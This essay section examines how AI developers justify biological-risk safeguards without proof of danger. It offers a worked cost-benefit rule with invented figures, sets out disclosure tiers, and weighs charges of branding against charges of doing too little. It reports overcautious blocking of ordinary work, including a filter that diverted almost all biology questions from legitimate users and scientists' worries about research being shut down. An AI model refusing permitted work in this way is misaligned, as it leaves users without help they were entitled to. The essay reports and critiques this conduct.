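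## Acting on uncertain or undisclosed findings

Developers can add safeguards to a model without proving that it is dangerous, but they need reasons to think the safeguards are worth their drawbacks. Outsiders can see only some of those reasons. Some critics accuse the companies of playing up the danger to improve their image, and others of doing too little about it.

### The precautionary defence

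Boaz Barak of OpenAI called it "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, though he also said he couldn't be sure that the model enabled novices to cause severe biological harm (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He argued that biology needs special care because materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought that without safeguards, the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge.

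That argument justifies safeguards, but Barak went further, writing that the risk was "very real" and that it was "definitely not true" any longer that models provide only what a search would find. SecureBio's tests of the agent partly supported him, since the agent was unusually good at finding and combining sources. But in a laboratory trial already under way, novices with other leading models did no better on the central tasks than novices with only the internet.

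NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented OpenAI's decision as a model for the industry. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran also reported OpenAI's finding that an attacker would probably need to consult the model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. But she left open how well the safeguards would resist attempts to bypass them, and how fast OpenAI could detect and stop an attacker.

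The best argument for acting early is that conclusive evidence may never come. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, explains in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. A developer that waited for proof could therefore fail to act until after an attack.

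### When a precaution is worth its cost

The defence amounts to a rule. A developer should add safeguards when

p × H × s > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm to expect if it is dangerous and unprotected, s is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is what the safeguards cost. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Input | Illustrative value | What outsiders can check |
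|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model seriously helps novices (p) | 5% | Test scores and published trials, but not the developer's own estimate |
| Extra chance of an attack each year if it does | 1 in 1,000 | Very little, because attacks are so rare |
| Deaths in such an attack | 100,000 | Past epidemics, but not the scenarios developers withhold |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | Anyone can substitute another figure |
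| Share of the harm that safeguards prevent (s) | 50% | Refusal tests on released models, but not the developer's monitoring |
| Yearly cost of the safeguards (C) | $10 million | Users' complaints, but not computing costs or lost sales |

A dangerous, unprotected model would cause 100 expected deaths a year, so H is $1 billion. Multiplying by 5% and then by 50% gives an expected benefit of $25 million a year, compared with a cost of $10 million. On these figures, the safeguards would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above 2%, so a developer could be right to use them even if it were 95% sure that its model was harmless.

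If the extra chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the benefit falls to $2.5 million and the same safeguards are no longer worth their cost. If the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 but the attack kills ten million people, the benefit is $2.5 billion. The decision therefore depends heavily on the inputs that outsiders are least able to check.

Experts disagree about the chance of an attack partly because they disagree about what prevents attacks now. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. That suggests a shortage of motivated attackers as well as of skill. Dario Amodei answers that AI could give skill to people who already have the motive. He may be right, but nobody knows how many such people there are,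 and the estimate of harm is proportional to that number.

The rule also shows why "cannot be ruled out" is an incomplete reason for a precaution. The phrase covers any probability above zero, and if the imagined harm is large enough, almost any precaution satisfies the rule. A developer that wanted outsiders to assess its reasoning could publish a range for p, even a wide one, along with the cost of its safeguards.

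A reason for one precaution does not by itself justify a more burdensome one. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from an American technology policy think tank, argues that banning open-source language models in response to the first warnings would have been "a severe overreaction". ITIF relied on early trials by RAND and OpenAI that were too small to show that the warnings were wrong, but its point about the burden of a ban is sound. A company can retune a filter on its own product within weeks, whereas a ban would affect every developer and user of open models and would be much harder to undo.

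A developer also doesn't bear all the harms or receive all the benefits that the rule should count. The public would suffer most of the harm from an attack, and scientists whose requests are blocked suffer part of the harm from overcautious filters. *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson's essay on the September 2026 misuse report, includes a scientist's worry that companies can decide by themselves which research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson has little sympathy with this and welcomes a company that flags problem cases. But even if Anthropic was right about every case, the scientist has identified a real harm that Anthropic has little commercial reason to count in full.

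### Why developers withhold details

Some of the inputs are missing for good reason. A precise account of how a model could help an attacker would tell attackers what to ask for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also warns of attention hazards, in which publicity gives people the idea of misusing AI. It sets out who should see what, with exceptions for unusually sensitive results.

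| Audience | What developers should share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, a harmless or redacted example, main results, human comparison scores and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full attack scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
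| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets |

Outsiders can use these recommendations to judge developers by a standard their own industry body wrote. Two of the omissions that Ho and Berg criticised, the range of possible scores in a trial and who did the red-teaming, belong in the Forum's public tier, because readers need them to interpret a result and neither would help an attacker. A third, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, is more debatable. Many of the experts behind the brief wanted to publish it, but there was no consensus, and the Forum suggested that developers might at least give the number of hours spent.

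The Forum also recommends publishing an example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous detail removed, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded included one. Those reports left out different things, which also makes a general appeal to secrecy less convincing. When one developer publishes something without apparent harm, a rival needs a specific reason to keep the equivalent secret.

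Some experts cited by the Forum think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and more need for outside review. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible security policy, but it means the public will get the least evidence for the most alarming announcements, so readers can't tell whether those warnings are well founded.

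Anthropic's claim that its newest models have not crossed CB-2 falls between the two cases. Anthropic denies that the models can replace a scarce specialist, which by this argument calls for more disclosure. But it also says that Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers, so some of the details behind the denial are probably dangerous.

### Summary statistics and vetted readers

Developers could publish much more about their results without publishing the content of the tests. For the weapons-acquisition trial, Anthropic could have given every participant's score, the range of possible scores and how often two graders agreed. For its expert sessions on CB-2, it could report how many specialists took part, how each rated the model before hearing the others' views, and how many thought it had crossed the threshold. These numbers would show whether a conclusion reflected broad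 agreement or the opinion of two or three people, without revealing a biological agent or a method.

Statistics can't show whether the experts asked the right questions, so somebody outside the company also has to read the records. SecureBio has done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say afterwards. David Relman, for instance, could not name the company whose model had alarmed him.

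A government body could choose the readers, which would stop developers from picking sympathetic ones. The United Kingdom has created an AI Biosecurity Lab that might one day do this, although *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times describes its purposes only as speeding up medical research and preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it ever reviewed those companies' risk claims, it would be relying on them for up to two-thirds of its support.

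### The charge of branding

When developers keep evidence private, some critics question their motives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that withholding Claude Mythos served Anthropic's "safety first" image and kept experts from validating its claims. She was discussing the model's cyber abilities and, according to the AI Now Institute's reproduction of her comments, objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false alarm rate. Ajder, another commentator in the same article, thought the claims looked substantial and rejected the idea of "security theatre".

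Khlaaf's point about access applies to biology, where reviewers likewise found no disclosed outside check of the findings on Mythos 5.1. The rest of her case doesn't apply to biology. It is fair to ask for the false-alarm rate of a tool that searches software for flaws, but a judgement about whether a model could replace a virologist has no direct equivalent.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic more broadly of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that favour the company (Fortune, 2025). Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his government post (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).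 Anthropic's support for regulation is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because a company that sincerely believed its warnings would support regulation too.

An anonymous biologist made the same charge about biology in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The biologist accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and pointed out that outsiders can't inspect the data, settings or answers behind most of its biological risk tests. The biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, a set of bioinformatics problems that Anthropic had made available, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes in it were from mice. In another, a sample supposedly contaminated with one organism showed no trace of it.

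If these errors are real, they are a reason to doubt that Anthropic handles biological data carefully. They are weak evidence about its motives, and careless tests could understate a danger as easily as exaggerate it. The biologist conceded that some of the criticisms might be mistaken and that the hidden tests could be "perfectly fine". The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells tests and training environments to AI developers, and the post's argument relies partly on Mechanize's essays.

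Anthropic's investments in biology are better evidence of a commercial interest. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* reports that the company bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in shares, appointed the head of the drugmaker Novartis to its board and opened its own biology laboratory. These investments give it more reason to want its models to look expert in biology. But the newspaper also reports that Amodei and Sam Altman asked Congress in June 2026 for stricter legal controls on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. That request fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, because such controls would mainly burden DNA suppliers and their customers and would do little to keep rival AI companies out of the market.

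### The charge that developers do too little

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, criticised Anthropic on the day it released Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, he wrote that the company had promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It was now applying ASL-3 protections, but its current policy lacked the kind of ASL-4 definition it had promised.

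Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, it added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching a threshold, and that these were still missing. He did correct his article to say that Anthropic had discussed the dropped promise in a marked-up document linked from the same page as its main list of policy changes, though the list itself did not highlight it.

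The word "quietly" is therefore a little unfair, though few readers would have found that document. The main criticism holds up. Anthropic weakened a specific promise before it came due, and the missing tests mattered because the company ruled out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4 on rather thin evidence the same day. Lovely was less persuasive about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which TIME had reported would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. He noted that Anthropic's website listed only four directors, but that doesn't show how many the trust had chosen. He also disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic, which would if anything have biased him towards praise.

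Other critics doubt the safeguards themselves. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that one expert compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

The two charges are compatible, since a company could advertise a danger and then skimp on guarding against it. But they imply different behaviour from a developer when its warnings start to cost it money.

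### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic said it had known this would frustrate legitimate users. It had since retrained the filter, and it reported that diversions had fallen by about 85%. If that figure is right, Anthropic now considers most of the requests it used to divert safe for Fable 5 to answer, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

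Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it properly. Anthropic wants these customers most in biology, and a company interested only in its image could have chosen something cheaper. But the broad filter also had a commercial advantage. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, so blocking biology let it start selling Fable 5 to everyone else sooner.

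The biologist on Cremieux's blog describes another possible harm. In June, Fable 5 went offline after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the biologist blamed this partly on the company's own alarming rhetoric. The dispute seems to have concerned cyber abilities more than biology. If the biologist is right about the cause, a developer that promotes its product by warning about its dangers risks government restrictions on it.

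### Consistency and withdrawals

In April 2025, OpenAI classified o3 as below its High threshold, although the model's results were close to those for which it classified ChatGPT agent as High in July. If warnings were mainly advertising, OpenAI would be expected to have issued one in April, since its test scores allowed it. The inconsistency is at least as much evidence that OpenAI warned too little in April as that it warned too much in July.

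*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went, within about three months, from denying that their models had dangerous abilities in biology to saying that their most powerful ones might. A warning that every leading company issues does little to set any of them apart. But it could still make the whole industry look good, and the companies may have influenced one another, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the warnings are true.

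Developers have a worse record on withdrawals. None appears to have taken back a declaration that a model had reached, or might have reached, a biological threshold. Anthropic had kept the option of moving Claude Opus 4 down to weaker protections, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 gave it a good opportunity to say whether the model had warranted ASL-3. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had newer and stronger models to worry about, so a withdrawal would have changed little in practice, but it would still have shown outsiders that the company revises its warnings downwards when the evidence is reassuring.

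The August change to Fable 5 was "a rewrite, not a removal", as The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* puts it, and Anthropic repeated that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It explained this as capabilities that such a person "could not find anywhere else". That claim is much stronger than saying a danger can't be ruled out. Supporting it would require a comparison with other companies' best models, which the announcement doesn't provide. Making this unsupported claim in a product announcement is the part of Anthropic's conduct that comes closest to what the critics mean by branding.

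### Motive and truth

Neither a company's sincerity nor its financial interest in a warning shows whether the warning is correct, and the same applies to sceptics' arguments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that researchers lack a good model of how information leads to an attack. The paper was written partly by employees of Cohere and Mistral AI, which compete with the companies issuing the warnings and could lose from strict rules. This does not weaken the argument, because readers can examine it for themselves.

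Motive matters more when readers can't examine the evidence. If OpenAI publishes a score and SecureBio gets nearly the same one, OpenAI's reasons for wanting a high score don't matter. But if Anthropic reports what unnamed experts concluded in sessions that outsiders can't review, the public has to decide how far to trust Anthropic, partly by considering its interests. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, a sensible reader would ignore the warning and rely on what tests, trials and outside reviews had already established.
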